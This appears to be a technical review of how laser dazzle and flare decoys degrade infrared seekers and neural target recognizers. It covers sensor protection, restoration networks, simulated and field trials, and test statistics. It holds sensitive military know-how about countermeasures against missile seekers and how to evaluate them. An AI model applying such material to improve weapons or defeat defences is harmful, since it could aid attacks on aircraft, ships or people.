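| False-alarm rate | A program keeps more dazzled targets only because it accepts almost anything |

*A Single Performance Characteristic for the Evaluation* tested seven seeker algorithms in simulated approaches. The reticle seeker had a circular field of view 6 milliradians across, while the imaging seekers had rectangular fields of 16 by 8 milliradians, about 4.5 times the area. This difference may be realistic, but it makes the effect of the algorithm harder to separate from that of the field of view. The basic centroid tracker and the fixed-template tracker performed poorly, as expected, so a network that beats only these two hasn't beaten the best classical methods.

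The choice of score can also change the ranking. *Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* tested five versions of YOLO on the same 558 road images with artificial sun flare, dirt and water droplets. It compared networks grouped by size, all trained on the same photo collection. YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 most often had the best results when the required overlap was 0.8 or 0.85, but YOLOv10 clearly led at 0.9 and 0.95. Testers should therefore fix the required overlap before they see the results.

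Testers can equalize false alarms by adjusting each recognizer's threshold on clean images until both produce, for example, one false target per 1,000 frames. The thresholds must then stay the same for the dazzled and flare-filled images. Running both recognizers with a narrow gate and then a wide one would best separate the effect of the recognizer from that of the search method. If changing the gate alters the number of break-locks more than changing the recognizer does, the search area matters more than the recognizer under those conditions.

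## Protecting the sensor and making the recognizer more robust

Protection in front of the sensor can preserve information that would otherwise never reach the recognizer, while changes to the recognizer only make better use of what the sensor has recorded.

### Fixed filters

The simplest protection is a filter that blocks the laser's wavelength and passes the rest of the band. Engineers state its strength as optical density. A density of d passes 10⁻ᵈ of the laser light, so a density of 6 passes a millionth. Under the cube-root law, that makes a saturated spot about 100 times narrower. The filter also blocks the scene's own light at those wavelengths, which reduces the signal in clean images. Blocking a tenth of the mid-wave band, for example, removes very roughly a tenth of a seeker's signal.

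In *Research on Laser Protection at the Fraunhofer IOSB*, an overview from a German applied research institute, Ritt, Walter and Eberle consider conventional filters adequate as long as the laser's wavelength is known. The wavelength is usually known in a laboratory, but a seeker's designer doesn't know which laser an aircraft will carry. A filter against every possible in-band laser would block the whole image.

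A filter meant to block the laser's wavelength may not fully protect the sensor. In a Belgian experiment, researchers pointed a 4.57 µm laser at a mid-wave thermal imager through two filters, neither designed to pass that wavelength. The laser still dazzled the imager, most noticeably through the filter whose passband was closest to the laser's wavelength. One likely reason is that real filters weaken light but don't block it completely. If the focused spot is a million times brighter than the saturation level, a filter with an optical density of 4 still leaves it 100 times brighter than that level.

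### Shorter integration time

A shorter integration time reduces dazzle at any wavelength because it reduces all the light a pixel collects. Lewis, Santos and Vandewal (2019), in *Mitigation of laser dazzle effects on a mid-wave infrared thermal imager*, illuminated a 640 by 512 pixel array with a 4.58 µm laser while the camera alternated between four integration times. The dazzled area shrank as the integration time decreased, but background contrast probably decreased too.

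Under the cube-root law, halving the width of the spot requires cutting the integration time to an eighth, which also weakens the target's signal. In the earlier example, the target exceeded its background by 200 electrons per pixel, about six times the noise, and was easy to see. With an eighth of the integration time, the difference falls to 25 electrons and the noise to about 15, including 10.5 electrons of readout noise, so the target is barely distinguishable in any single pixel.

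If a camera alternates between integration times, a program can take the area around the laser from short exposures and the dim parts of the scene from long ones, rather than compromising on a single integration time. But with four settings at 100 frames per second, each setting recurs only 25 times per second, and a fast target moves between exposures. Combining exposures also doesn't remove every error. In the rangefinder experiment, the false detection of a train remained after the exposures were combined.

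### Separate spectral channels

The colour filters in an ordinary camera overlap, so a green laser can also saturate the red and blue pixels. Fraunhofer researchers built a camera that separates the colours much more strictly, using beam splitters to send blue, green and red light to three different sensors and extra filters to keep stray colours out of each. They calculated that each channel passes at most about a millionth of the light from outside its band.

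Their program then averages the three images, ignoring saturated pixels. If a pixel is saturated in all three channels, the program treats the source as broadband, like the sun, and keeps the pixel. When a 656 nm laser overexposed nearly the whole red image, the combined grey image kept good contrast. A colour version did too, but its colours were badly distorted, which could mislead a network trained on normal photographs.

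A later design avoids the distortion with two channels that each receive several narrow bands of blue, green and red light. A laser's wavelength falls in a band belonging to one channel, so the other still supplies a normal colour picture. Lasers at different wavelengths could still blind both channels, and adding channels makes the camera larger and more complex. The camera also loses some of the scene's light in the gaps between the bands.

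Another Fraunhofer camera filters out the laser's colour only in the part of the picture that the laser hits. A grating spreads each point of the scene into a spectrum across an array of tiny mirrors. The controller tilts the mirrors that the laser hits, and a second grating recombines the remaining colours. This weakens the laser light about 35,000-fold on average. The controller takes tens of milliseconds to react, so the laser can still spoil the first frames. Tilting more mirrors removes more glare but also darkens that part of the picture and lowers its contrast.

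Researchers at Fraunhofer have long judged sensor protection by what software can still recognize. In *Protection performance evaluation regarding imaging sensors hardened against laser dazzling*, Ritt, Koerber and colleagues (2014) tested two protection technologies using automatic triangle recognition. They concluded that every existing method had its own drawbacks and none protected sensors sufficiently.

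### Phase masks and restored pictures

A phase mask is a transparent plate whose thickness varies across the lens opening. It delays some parts of the light more than others, so a laser spreads over a wide pattern instead of focusing to a small spot. The mask works instantly and absorbs very little light. But it also blurs the scene, so software has to restore every frame, even when no laser is present.

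In *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024), Peng, Fleet and colleagues used a mask that lowers the laser's peak about a thousandfold. Their restoration network first fills in clipped areas and removes noise, then reverses the mask's known blur and finally refines the details. They trained it on 10,000 images with simulated lasers. A second network learned to distinguish restored images from real ones, which pushed the restoration network towards realistic results.

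They claim to restore images with laser peaks of up to a million times saturation, which may damage an unprotected sensor. But if the mask dims such a peak a thousandfold, the peak is still 1,000 times saturation. The mask can therefore protect the sensor from damage while part of the image remains clipped.

Spreading the light of a strong beam can enlarge the saturated area. Suppose a mask spreads a beam evenly over 5,000 pixels. If the beam carries enough light to fill 1,000 pixel wells, it saturates none of them, provided light from the scene leaves enough room in each well. If it carries enough to fill 10,000 wells, it saturates all 5,000 pixels, whereas with an ordinary lens that scattered no light it would saturate only a few hundred.

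Peng and colleagues measured the restored pictures by their peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(maximum brightness / typical error)

A PSNR of 28 decibels (dB) corresponds to a typical error of about 4% of the brightness range, and 22 dB to about 8%. The table shows selected networks. The three SGAN versions are the paper's own, and DeepRFT is an existing restoration network.

| Network | PSNR in simulation (dB) | PSNR in the laboratory (dB) |
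|---|---|---|
| SGAN-F | 27.67 | 22.13 |
| DeepRFT | 26.76 | 22.77 |
| SGAN-E | 26.71 | 24.80 |
| SGAN-B | 24.77 | 26.03 |

In the laboratory, these four networks rank in exactly the reverse order. Peng and colleagues suspect the cause is reflections inside the lens, which their simulation left out and which produced ghost patterns in the restored images. The laboratory figures come from just two images of one scene, one with the laser and one without, so the new ranking is uncertain too, but the best network in simulation clearly lost its advantage on real optics.

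In *Learning to See Through Flare* (August 2025), Peng and colleagues also used a network to design the mask. This network takes a position on the lens opening and outputs the mask's height there. They first trained the mask and the restoration network together, so that the mask would weaken the laser while preserving the scene's light. They then froze the mask and continued training the restoration network alone. The 100,000 training images covered lasers across the whole visible spectrum.

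The new system improved the quality of restored images by an average of 10.1% over the older mask, measured by the absolute difference in brightness from the true image. If that means 10.1% less error, an average error of 10 brightness levels would fall to about 9. The average covers seven laser strengths, from no laser to a million times saturation. At the four weakest, a thousandfold reduction is enough to bring the laser's peak down to saturation or below, so over half of the test images probably had little clipping to repair.

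All of this was simulated, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much more the new mask suppresses the laser than the older one did, with five times on average in the text and 100 times in a figure caption. The system may well be better, but the 2024 laboratory results are a good reason to wait for a test with a real mask.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a different mask in *Wavefront coding for laser protection of electro-optical imaging systems*, using a plastic phase plate mounted on a camera lens and a pulsed green laser. The plate lowered the peak intensity on the sensor about 6-fold at 18 m and 30-fold at 76 m. The reduction was larger at 76 m mainly because the ordinary lens used for comparison focused the beam more tightly at that distance. The energy needed to damage the sensor rose by similar factors.

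The restored images averaged 24.49 dB without the laser and 24.28 dB with it. The small difference is encouraging, but the mask always degrades the image, and even without a laser the typical error is about 6%. Restoring one image of 512 by 512 pixels took about 50 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, during which a missile closing at 600 m per second travels 30 m. *Sinusoidal phase mask for balancing laser suppression*, also from 2026, addresses the same trade-off between weakening the laser and keeping detail, and in its tests a wave-shaped mask performed better than the alternatives.

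Deliberate defocus has a similar effect without a phase mask. Meyer, Henrichsen and colleagues (2025), in *Laser Protection via Jointly Learned Defocus and Image Reconstruction*, placed a patterned aperture in front of a defocused camera and trained software to sharpen the result. Their tests to destruction suggest that the sensor then tolerates about 1,000 times as much laser radiation. Dippon, Limbach and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing sensor resilience to laser damage across wavelengths through off-focus imaging*, built a version that runs on a small onboard computer in close to real time. A second camera records sharp pictures for further training, which could reduce the dependence on simulation.

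### Whether a restored picture helps recognition

These restoration studies measured image quality or resistance to damage, not whether a detector or tracker still found its target. A restored image can score well on quality even if a small target has been erased. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, a target of 5 by 5 pixels covers 0.04% of the area. If the network replaces the target with background that is 50 brightness levels darker, the average error over the whole image rises by only 0.02 levels.

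Generative restoration also risks filling in detail that the network memorized in training. Liu and colleagues say that their network can generate "realistic details" in saturated areas from the neighbouring pixels, and they point to well-restored clothing buttons and lettering. Some of this detail may come from the training images instead. They made 3,200 samples from 800 captures by moving the laser spot, then divided the samples into training and test sets. Unless they kept all versions of each capture in the same set, some test scenes also appeared in training.

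A phase mask spreads the light from each part of the target more widely than an ordinary lens does. Some of that light may therefore land outside the clipped area, and the network can use it to reconstruct the part of the target that was clipped. If all the light from that part falls inside the clipped area, the mask does not help.

The restored picture also lacks the white patch that would have signalled dazzling to the recognizer. A safer design would send a map of the clipped pixels along with the picture, so that the tracker could give less weight to a target found mostly inside those pixels. A fair test would run the same detector on the dazzled frames, the restored frames and clean frames from a camera without a mask.

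Restoration can hurt recognition when an image doesn't need it. *From Fog to Failure* describes a program that removes haze before object detection. The program improved detection in fog but worsened it on clear images. Haze isn't laser light, but the result supports restoring only the frames that need it.

### Training with glare and decoys

Designers can prepare a recognizer for glare by adding artificial glare to its training images while keeping the correct labels. No published study seems to have tested a target detector trained this way against laser dazzle. The closest measured gain comes from simulated robots. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) shone spots of light on scenes in which a neural network controlled a robot arm, then retrained the network with altered colours and brightness. The table gives the share of tasks completed in one group of tests.

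| Training | No added light | Random spots | Spots chosen to cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| With altered images | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |

Performance on clean images fell by less than two percentage points, but this understates the loss, because the researchers found that the network had learned to ignore colour, which these tasks hardly required. A thermal seeker's images have no colour, but training with random changes in brightness could similarly teach it to ignore the heat differences that distinguish an engine from a flare. Tests on clean images therefore need to include targets that can be recognized only by those differences.

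Hiding parts of the training images has been less successful. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020) covered random parts of thermal images with rectangles copied from the background, but this didn't improve detection in single images. The results may differ because the light spots mostly changed how objects looked, which a network can learn to tolerate, while the rectangles removed objects from view, and training can't recover missing pixels.

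Artificial dazzle, like simulated flares, has to resemble the real thing. Peng and colleagues suggest further training on real images to make up for what their simulation left out.

Decoys in the training set need realistic images and their own labels, but a single "decoy" label may not cover a new type. Training on many decoys could also make the network reject real targets that resemble them, such as an aircraft with its afterburner lit, so designers should measure how many real targets the network misses on clean images as well as how many decoys it rejects.

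### Flagging spoiled frames and predicting through them

A separate program can check each frame for laser light before the recognizer's result is used. *Laser interference scene recognition method based on deep learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a patent held by China's National University of Defense Technology, describes a network that labels each frame as disturbed by a laser or not. Software to suppress the laser then runs only on the disturbed frames. The patent is evidence that the idea is being pursued, but it does not establish that the method works reliably.

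In *Evaluation method of laser jamming effect based on deep learning*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained YOLOv5 on 3,020 pictures of laser jamming to locate the dazzled area, grade its severity and calculate its share of the image. They report an accuracy above 80%. Knowing where the glare is helps a tracker more than knowing only whether jamming is present, because detections of a target far from the glare may still be reliable.

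False alarms are the main drawback on clean images. At 50 frames per second, a check that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames interrupts the tracker about once every two seconds. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would remove most isolated errors but delay the response to a real laser by two frames, or 40 milliseconds.

The flag doesn't have to switch the recognizer off. Many trackers combine the predicted position with the measured one:

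x = x_pred + K(z − x_pred), where K = P / (P + R)

Here z is the measured position, and P and R are the variances of the prediction and the measurement. With P = 4 and R = 1, K is 0.8, so a measurement 10 pixels from the prediction moves the estimate by 8 pixels. If the program raises R to 100 for a flagged frame, K falls to 0.04 and the estimate moves by 0.4 pixels. The estimate then stays close to the prediction, so a brief false alarm does little harm unless the target is turning sharply.

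The prediction becomes less certain with each frame that contributes little, so P grows and K rises again. After a long disturbance the tracker starts to follow the doubtful measurements, so the method, like coasting, only works for short gaps.

### A second band or sensor

A second camera in another band can keep working while a laser blinds the first. For example, a 4.6 µm laser is out of band for a long-wave camera, and a visible laser can't directly saturate a mid-wave one. The cameras can sit side by side, because a 5 cm gap shifts a target 1 km away by only 0.05 milliradians between the two images, about a tenth of a pixel for a 128 by 128 array with a 4° field of view.

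How the program combines the two images matters as much as the extra camera. If a single network receives both, glare in one image can corrupt the features it computes from the pair. Training the network with one image blanked at random should reduce its dependence on either. With a separate recognizer for each image, glare in one doesn't affect the other's output, but the program then needs a rule for disagreements. If it always accepts the detection with the higher confidence score, a confident false detection in the dazzled band can replace a correct one in the clean band. A flag indicating whether each camera is dazzled would help the program choose between them.

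The second camera adds weight, cost and power use, and it may contribute little on clean images if the target has poor contrast in its band. Both cameras can also fail together, because a laser that heats a shared window can reduce contrast in two thermal bands, and a flare is bright in both. The second band helps against flares mainly by allowing a colour check, which a spectrally matched flare can pass.

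## Reproducing the effects in simulation, the laboratory and the field

To find out whether a recognizer or protective measure works, testers must expose it to glare and decoys under known conditions. They can do this in software, on a bench with a real laser and camera, with a projector that shows a real seeker an artificial scene, or outdoors. Later methods in this list are generally more realistic, but each run costs more and the tester has less control.

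| Method | What it reproduces | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| Glare added to recorded images | Real scenes, as often as needed | The camera's own reaction to the light |
| Rendered infrared scenes | Exact temperatures, distances and target positions | Anything missing from the models |
| Real laser and camera on a bench | Lens, sensor and readout | Distance, weather and movement |
| Projected scenes | A real seeker's response to its own steering | Very bright sources and fine detail |
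| Outdoor or airborne trial | Air, vibration and aiming | Repetition, and conditions that safety rules exclude |

### Glare added to recorded images

The crudest simulation pastes a white disk over part of a recorded image. The disk hides the target as a saturated spot would, but leaves every other pixel unchanged. In a real camera, the lens also scatters light outside the spot, automatic exposure or gain may darken the whole picture, and the readout may add stripes. If the camera cuts its exposure to a quarter, a ship that was 20 brightness levels above the sea is 5 levels above it, even far from the spot. With a pasted disk the difference stays at 20, so the simulation overstates how well the recognizer works under dazzling.

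The disk can also make a recognizer look worse than it is, because its perfectly sharp rim may produce a stronger false outline than the hazy border of a real spot.

A program that adds a softer glow to a photograph has to add light rather than pixel values, because most photographs store brightness on a curved scale. On that scale, a value of 128 out of 255 stands for about 22% of the maximum light, and doubling the light raises the value to about 175. Adding 128 to 128 saturates the pixel instead.

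The simulation by Peng and colleagues is far more detailed, since it calculates diffraction, lens flare, noise and clipping. But it keeps the gain fixed, so the camera never adjusts to the glare, and it discards the charge that overflows a pixel. It also produces separate images rather than sequences, so it can't test a tracker. Before training, the program shrinks the images from 2,048 to 256 pixels a side, which reduces a target 8 pixels wide to one pixel.

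The simulated conditions also matter. Peng and colleagues spread the strengths of their training lasers evenly between zero and two million times saturation. About 95% of the lasers were therefore stronger than 100,000 times saturation, and only one in 2,000 was at or below 1,000 times. Yet four of the seven strengths in their test were at or below 1,000 times. Spacing the training strengths evenly on a logarithmic scale would have given weak and strong lasers similar shares.

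### How the IRShips images were made

In a rendered scene, the tester knows every temperature, distance and target position exactly. Westlake rendered the 972,000 long-wave infrared images in IRShips, on which he trained his ship detector. Security concerns make real thermal images of warships hard to collect and publish. Recording is also expensive; the equipment for one set of 1,000 image pairs of ships cost about $40,000.

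He started with three-dimensional models of three corvettes, three frigates, three destroyers and a car ferry. Most came from the simulation software or online libraries. He found no accurate model of the American Zumwalt destroyer, so he built one from photographs. He divided each ship's surfaces into named groups, 92 per ship on average, so that a program could give each group its own temperature. The program started from 20 °C and varied the temperatures at random within set rules to produce nine heat patterns per ship.

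CounterSim, the engagement simulator that Gray and colleagues had also used, then rendered the 90 resulting models. It calculated the radiation from each surface between 8 and 14 µm and the share that the atmosphere would let through to a virtual camera. In each simulation, the ship turned on the spot through a full circle, by one degree per frame. Westlake repeated this at ten distances, with the camera looking horizontally or downwards at 10° or 20°:

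10 ships × 9 heat patterns × 10 distances × 3 camera angles × 360 bearings = 972,000 images

Westlake chose distances from 10 km down to 1 km by dividing 10 km by each whole number from 1 to 10. A ship's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so it grows by the same number of pixels at each step. A ship 150 m long, seen from the side, spans about 73 pixels at 10 km, 146 at 5 km and 219 at 3.3 km. Equal steps in distance would have produced many images in which the ship had almost the same small size.

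To label the images, he rendered the ships again at a uniform 100 °C against a black background. A program could then find each ship's outline and draw a box around it without human judgement.

The simulator's sea and sky were smooth, so Westlake added texture from ordinary photographs: 25 of the sea, 10 of clouds and 30 of icebergs, coasts and structures such as wind turbines. Each time the training program loads an image, it picks photographs at random, crops and sometimes flips them, and scales their brightness to a plausible temperature range. It then places them behind or around the ship, so the network rarely receives exactly the same image twice. The clutter has realistic shapes, but its heat pattern is partly invented because the photographs record reflected light, and a white building that looks bright in sunshine isn't necessarily warm.

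The images are also less varied than their number suggests, because they show only ten ships and neighbouring frames differ by one degree of rotation. For testing whether a detector would recognize an unfamiliar class of ship, the sample size is closer to ten than to 972,000.

The rendered videos don't show missile approaches either, because the distance stays fixed in each one. A full turn takes 36 seconds, during which a missile flying at 300 m per second would cover almost 11 km. To measure break-lock, a tester would have to render complete approaches. A dazzle test would also need a model of scatter and saturation in the seeker's own lens and sensor.

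Westlake recommends testing on both synthetic and real images and analyzing any difference between the scores. He separates validation, which guides choices during development, from testing, which measures the finished program. Most studies of infrared ship recognition have had too few images for both, and he suspects that some researchers tuned their programs on the test images. When the images are secret, he suggests techniques that let outsiders test a program on encrypted images without seeing them.

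### A real laser on a bench

With a real camera, testers don't have to model the lens or the readout, and they can check a simulation against the result. Stein and Stern, for example, took the conditions for saturation from other researchers' measurements on a different camera and found by experiment that similar conditions held for their own. According to *Visible laser dazzle* (2016), the NATO group SET-198 combined computer models with laboratory and field tests, and varied the laser's wavelength and power and the type of camera. It measured the effect with automatic character recognition and used human observers to check the software's results.

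A short bench introduces a focusing error. The camera has to focus on a target a few metres away, but the laser beam arrives nearly parallel, as if from a great distance. If a lens with a focal length of 50 mm and an aperture of 25 mm is focused at 5 m, a parallel beam that fills the aperture forms a disk about 0.25 mm wide on the sensor, or 50 pixels of 5 µm each. A camera focused at long range would form a tiny spot, so the peak intensity on the bench is much weaker than in the field. A collimator, an extra lens that makes the nearby target appear distant, removes this problem.

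The few metres of still air in a laboratory can't reproduce the turbulence along a path of several kilometres, which makes a beam flicker and wander. A bench laser also usually stays exactly on the lens, while a turret on a moving aircraft has to track it continually. These differences mostly make the laser more effective on the bench than in the field.

### Projected scenes and their limited brightness

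In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer draws the scene and a projector sends it into the seeker's lens as infrared light. The seeker calculates a steering command, a second program calculates the missile's motion, and the computer redraws the scene from the new position. If the seeker follows a flare, the simulated missile turns towards the flare and the aircraft drifts out of view. The test measures break-lock time and miss distance for real seeker hardware without a missile launch.

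Bryant and Solomon call infrared scene projection a critical laboratory tool for evaluating imagers and their algorithms. They also list a wider brightness range, which matters especially for countermeasures, as a research goal.

Many projectors use an array of tiny heated resistors, which limits the temperatures they can simulate. SBIR specifies a maximum effective temperature of 675 K in the 3–5 µm band for its *MIRAGE-H* projector, falling to 650 K once the projector corrects for differences between its pixels. In the 8–12 µm band, the limit is 500 K.

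By Planck's law, engine metal at 450 °C emits about 1.8 times as much at 4 µm as a surface at 377 °C, and a flare at 2,000 °C emits about 65 times as much as that surface. The projector can't show either the engine or the flare at full brightness. If it showed both at its maximum, the seeker would receive equally bright patches from them, and any check based on intensity would fail because of the projector's limit.

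The seeker's settings determine whether such a projector can saturate it. If a mid-wave seeker's pixels saturate at a scene temperature of 150 °C, the projector's brightest pixel delivers about 20 times the saturation level at 4 µm. If a shorter integration time raises the saturation temperature to 500 °C, the projector can't saturate the pixels.

A laser's peak can reach thousands or millions of times the saturation level, far above even 20 times. A projector can't produce such a peak, so the tester must draw the white area and the haze into the scene. The seeker therefore receives the tester's estimate of its lens flare, and any error in that estimate carries over into the result.

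Engineers have tried to extend the temperature range of a resistor array by combining it with infrared laser diodes. Arrays of light-emitting diodes can also simulate high temperatures, but they emit in a narrow band, so the apparent temperature depends on which wavelengths the seeker detects. They are therefore poorly suited to testing a colour check, which compares two bands. For dazzle, testers can feed a real laser into the seeker alongside the projected target, as Lewis and colleagues did with mirrors.

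Projectors are also limited in how cold a scene they can show. The coldest scene in SBIR's specification is 285 K, about 12 °C, but a clear sky can appear far colder. When it does, an aircraft stands out less against the projected sky than against the real one.

Delay in the pictures causes a further error. If the seeker turns at 5° per second and each new picture arrives 10 milliseconds late, the target is 0.05° out of place, which is 1.6 pixels for a 128 by 128 array with a 4° field of view. This alone could make a tracker with a narrow gate lose the target. Some tests avoid the delay by playing a stored sequence, and SBIR offers a recorder for this. But a stored scene doesn't respond when the seeker turns towards a decoy, so the test is no longer hardware-in-the-loop and can't produce a miss distance.

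### Cable cars and drones

In October 2018, the NATO research group SET-249 held a joint trial at a German military test site in Oberjettenberg. The group mounted cameras in a cable car and aimed lasers at them from the base station, so the beams followed a sloping path through open air, as they would between the ground and an aircraft. Eberle, Kinerk and colleagues describe four sets of measurements in *NATO SET-249 joint measurement campaign on laser dazzle effects in airborne scenarios*.

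In one experiment, researchers placed one camera inside an aircraft canopy and another outside it. The canopy, which had been used on an aircraft, substantially changed the dazzle pattern. This supports the suspicion that a seeker's worn or dirty dome would produce more glare than the clean lens of a laboratory camera. A tester who removes the dome for convenience may therefore measure a different effect.

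The group then dazzled ordinary visible-light cameras, including one with a fisheye lens of a type common on very small drones, and found that the dazzled area grew with the laser's irradiance. It also tested a British device that detects laser light and records its wavelength, irradiance, pulse rate and direction. Such a recorder is useful in any outdoor trial because without it the tester knows how much light left the laser but not how much reached the camera. Finally, the group collected images from Fraunhofer's protected cameras under field conditions.

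A cable car is a good compromise between a laboratory bench and an aircraft for dazzle tests. It carries the camera high above the ground along a path that testers can repeat exactly, but it doesn't manoeuvre. The published results describe the pattern and extent of the dazzle but don't include detection rates for a neural recognizer.

In *Study on the Performance of Laser Device for Attacking Miniature UAVs* (2024), Wu, Huang and colleagues from the test centre of NORINCO, a Chinese arms manufacturer, tested lasers against flying drones. A small commercial drone flew towards the laser on a fixed route with its camera pointed at the laser throughout. They counted a success when the camera produced no usable image for at least 3 seconds. They then switched the laser off and classed the effect as dazzle if the picture returned and as permanent blinding if it didn't.

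This recovery check is simple and worth copying, because temporary dazzle and permanent damage look the same while the laser is on. The article reports that one laser left the camera blind and that the picture mostly returned to normal after the other, but elsewhere it says that both drones were permanently blinded. It doesn't give the number of flights, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

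The explanation for the difference is also doubtful. Wu, Huang and colleagues calculate that the blinded camera received more than ten times its full-well charge and the dazzled one about three times. They describe the full-well charge as that of one pixel, but their figures work out only if it is that of the whole 20-million-pixel chip. A lens concentrates the light on far fewer pixels, so the peak must have been much stronger. Damage also usually requires at least a million times as much light as saturation, so it is implausible that a rise from three to ten times the full-well charge separates dazzling from blinding.

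A camera that constantly faces the laser is close to the best case for the defender. Requiring a total loss of the image for 3 seconds makes the test harder for the defender, because a recognizer could lose a small target much earlier, while most of the picture is still clear. The test measures only whether a pilot or a program has any picture, so the point at which a recognizer fails remains unknown.

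### Laser safety as a limit on trials

A beam that misses the camera continues until something stops it. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina. Near-infrared beams are especially dangerous because people can't see them, so they don't blink or look away. The front of the eye absorbs mid-wave and long-wave infrared, so those beams mainly threaten the cornea and the skin.

Field trials need a site where no person or aircraft can enter the beam or a strong reflection of it. For NATO laser operations at the Pabradė range in Lithuania, assessors surveyed the site, analyzed the terrain and recommended a new assessment every three years. Researchers may therefore be unable to add a run at dusk or from another direction at short notice.

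These restrictions also limit which conditions the data cover. If a site permits the beam only towards one hillside in clear weather, the results include no fog, low sun or town in the background. A recognizer's success rate may be accurate for that site but of little use for predicting its performance in a harbour at night.

Many experiments on people also need an ethics committee's approval. In *Simulating laser dazzling using augmented and virtual reality*, Henrichsen, Ritt and colleagues (2021) propose replacing the laser with a virtual bright spot on a headset, and they compare the result with published experiments using real lasers. For camera tests, researchers can similarly measure the dazzle pattern once with a real laser under safe conditions, then add it to as many images as they need.

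### Measuring the effect

A dazzled frame, a lost track and a missed target are different outcomes, and testers measure each in its own way.

| Measure | What testers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image similarity | Difference between dazzled and clean pixels | Where the damage lies |
| Feature similarity | Change in a network's internal values | Whether the change affects the decision |
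| Detection score | Correct, missed and false boxes | The order of the errors in time |
| Time to break-lock | Time from the start of the light to loss of the target | Whether the tracker recovers |
| Reacquisition | Share of losses after which the tracker finds the right target, and how long it takes | Whether enough time remains to steer |
| Miss distance | Closest approach to the target | Why the missile missed |

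Image measures are popular because they don't require a recognizer, but they can fail to reflect the loss of a target, as they can with restored pictures. For example, a frame of 512 by 512 pixels might have a background brightness of 100 and contain a drone of 10 by 10 pixels at 140. A white patch that covers a tenth of the frame, well away from the drone, changes pixel brightness by an average of 15.5 levels. A white patch of 12 by 12 pixels directly over the drone changes it by an average of 0.07 levels. By this measure the first frame is more than 200 times as badly damaged, but a detector may still find the drone in the first frame and cannot find it in the second.

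Automatic grading has the same weakness if the grades describe only the image. Fan and colleagues trained four sizes of YOLOv5 for 300 rounds each on their 3,020 images, aiming to replace subjective assessments of laser jamming with a repeatable one. Their reported accuracy measures how well the network reproduces the labels, not how often a seeker loses its target at each grade. Researchers could measure this by running a tracker on dazzled video, grading the same frames and checking whether break-lock becomes more common as the grade rises.

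Research on human vision has a similar gap. *Assessment of shooting performance degradation by laser dazzling* reports trials in a shooting simulator at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, also under SET-249. Dazzle reduces the usable field of view, but it was still uncertain how far this reduction explained the loss of shooting performance. The contents of *High-Power Lasers and Technologies for Optical Countermeasures III* (2025), the proceedings of a conference in Madrid, list two dazzle studies, both on shooting performance.

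Feature similarity is an attempt to measure damage that matters to a network. Researchers run the clean and the dazzled image through a convolutional network and compare the values in its internal layers. They don't have to mark the target or the laser spot by hand, and hiding an important object should change the features more than hiding empty sky. One common comparison is the cosine similarity:

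similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists of feature values from the two images, and a similarity of 1 means that the two lists have the same proportions. If a = (10, 1) and b = (10, −1), the similarity is 0.98, but a network that accepts a target only when the second value is positive would miss the target in the dazzled image, b. Real networks have thousands of features, which makes such an extreme case less likely, but a high similarity still doesn't guarantee the same decision.

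The average time to break-lock can be misleading because many runs end before the tracker loses the target. Suppose ten runs last 20 seconds each. The tracker loses the target after 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds in four of them and holds it to the end in the other six. The average of the four losses is 5 seconds, but the median time to break-lock across all ten runs is more than 20 seconds. A graph of the share of runs still on target at each moment avoids this problem.

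Miss distance depends partly on when the seeker loses the target. If an aircraft begins to turn with an acceleration of 20 m/s² just as the seeker loses it, and the missile continues towards the predicted point, the aircraft is ½ × 20 × t² metres from that point after t seconds. The error is 2.5 m if the loss occurs half a second before impact, and 90 m if it occurs 3 seconds before. A ship moving at 30 knots covers only about 46 m in 3 seconds, so a missile that did not correct for this movement could still hit a ship 150 m long.

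### How many runs are enough

Suppose a tracker keeps its target in all of n independent runs. If its true success rate were R, the probability of this result would be Rⁿ. To claim a success rate of at least R with confidence C, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R

To show 95% reliability at 95% confidence, the tester needs 59 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 93 runs in total. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, which is easy in simulation but very expensive with aircraft.

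A perfect success rate is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In a live trial at the Vidsel range in Sweden, a British laser countermeasure reportedly defeated every infrared missile. If the testers had fired five missiles, for example, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate was at least 55%. The testers also fired several missiles at once, and simultaneous shots share the same weather and aircraft, so they aren't fully independent.

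The same calculation applies to safety records. AeroVironment (2026), which makes a counter-drone laser, says its team has engaged more than a thousand drones in over 66 test events in four years without incident. With 1,000 independent engagements, the incident rate would be below 0.3% at 95% confidence. If outcomes within an event are strongly correlated, the effective sample size is closer to 66, and the upper limit rises to about 4.4% per event. Both figures rely on the company's own count and its definition of an incident.

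Video frames are even less independent than repeated engagements. Statisticians describe the dependence with a within-run correlation, ρ. It is 0 if frames from one run are no more alike than frames from different runs, and 1 if all the frames in a run give the same result. For N frames in total and m frames per run, the equivalent number of independent frames is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Sixty runs of 100 frames produce 6,000 frames. If frames within a run have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 6,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 119 independent frames. If a detector finds the target in 90% of the 6,000 frames, the margin of error is about ±5.4 percentage points. Treating all the frames as independent would give about ±0.8 points.

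Recording more frames per run adds little to the effective sample size. With 1,000 frames per run, the same 60 runs would be worth 120 independent frames, while doubling the number of runs to 120 would double the effective sample size. For break-lock, each run gives one result, lock lost or not lost, so the sample size is 60 however many frames the camera records.

Testing a learned and a classical recognizer on the same recordings can make better use of a small number of runs. Suppose that in 100 runs, both succeed in 80, both fail in 8, only the learned recognizer succeeds in 10, and only the classical one succeeds in 2. The success rates are 90% and 82%, but only the 12 runs with different outcomes help distinguish the recognizers. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result favours the learned recognizer,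 though not overwhelmingly.

### Random trials and the worst case

All these calculations assume that future conditions resemble the sample and occur in similar proportions. An opponent can break that assumption on purpose.

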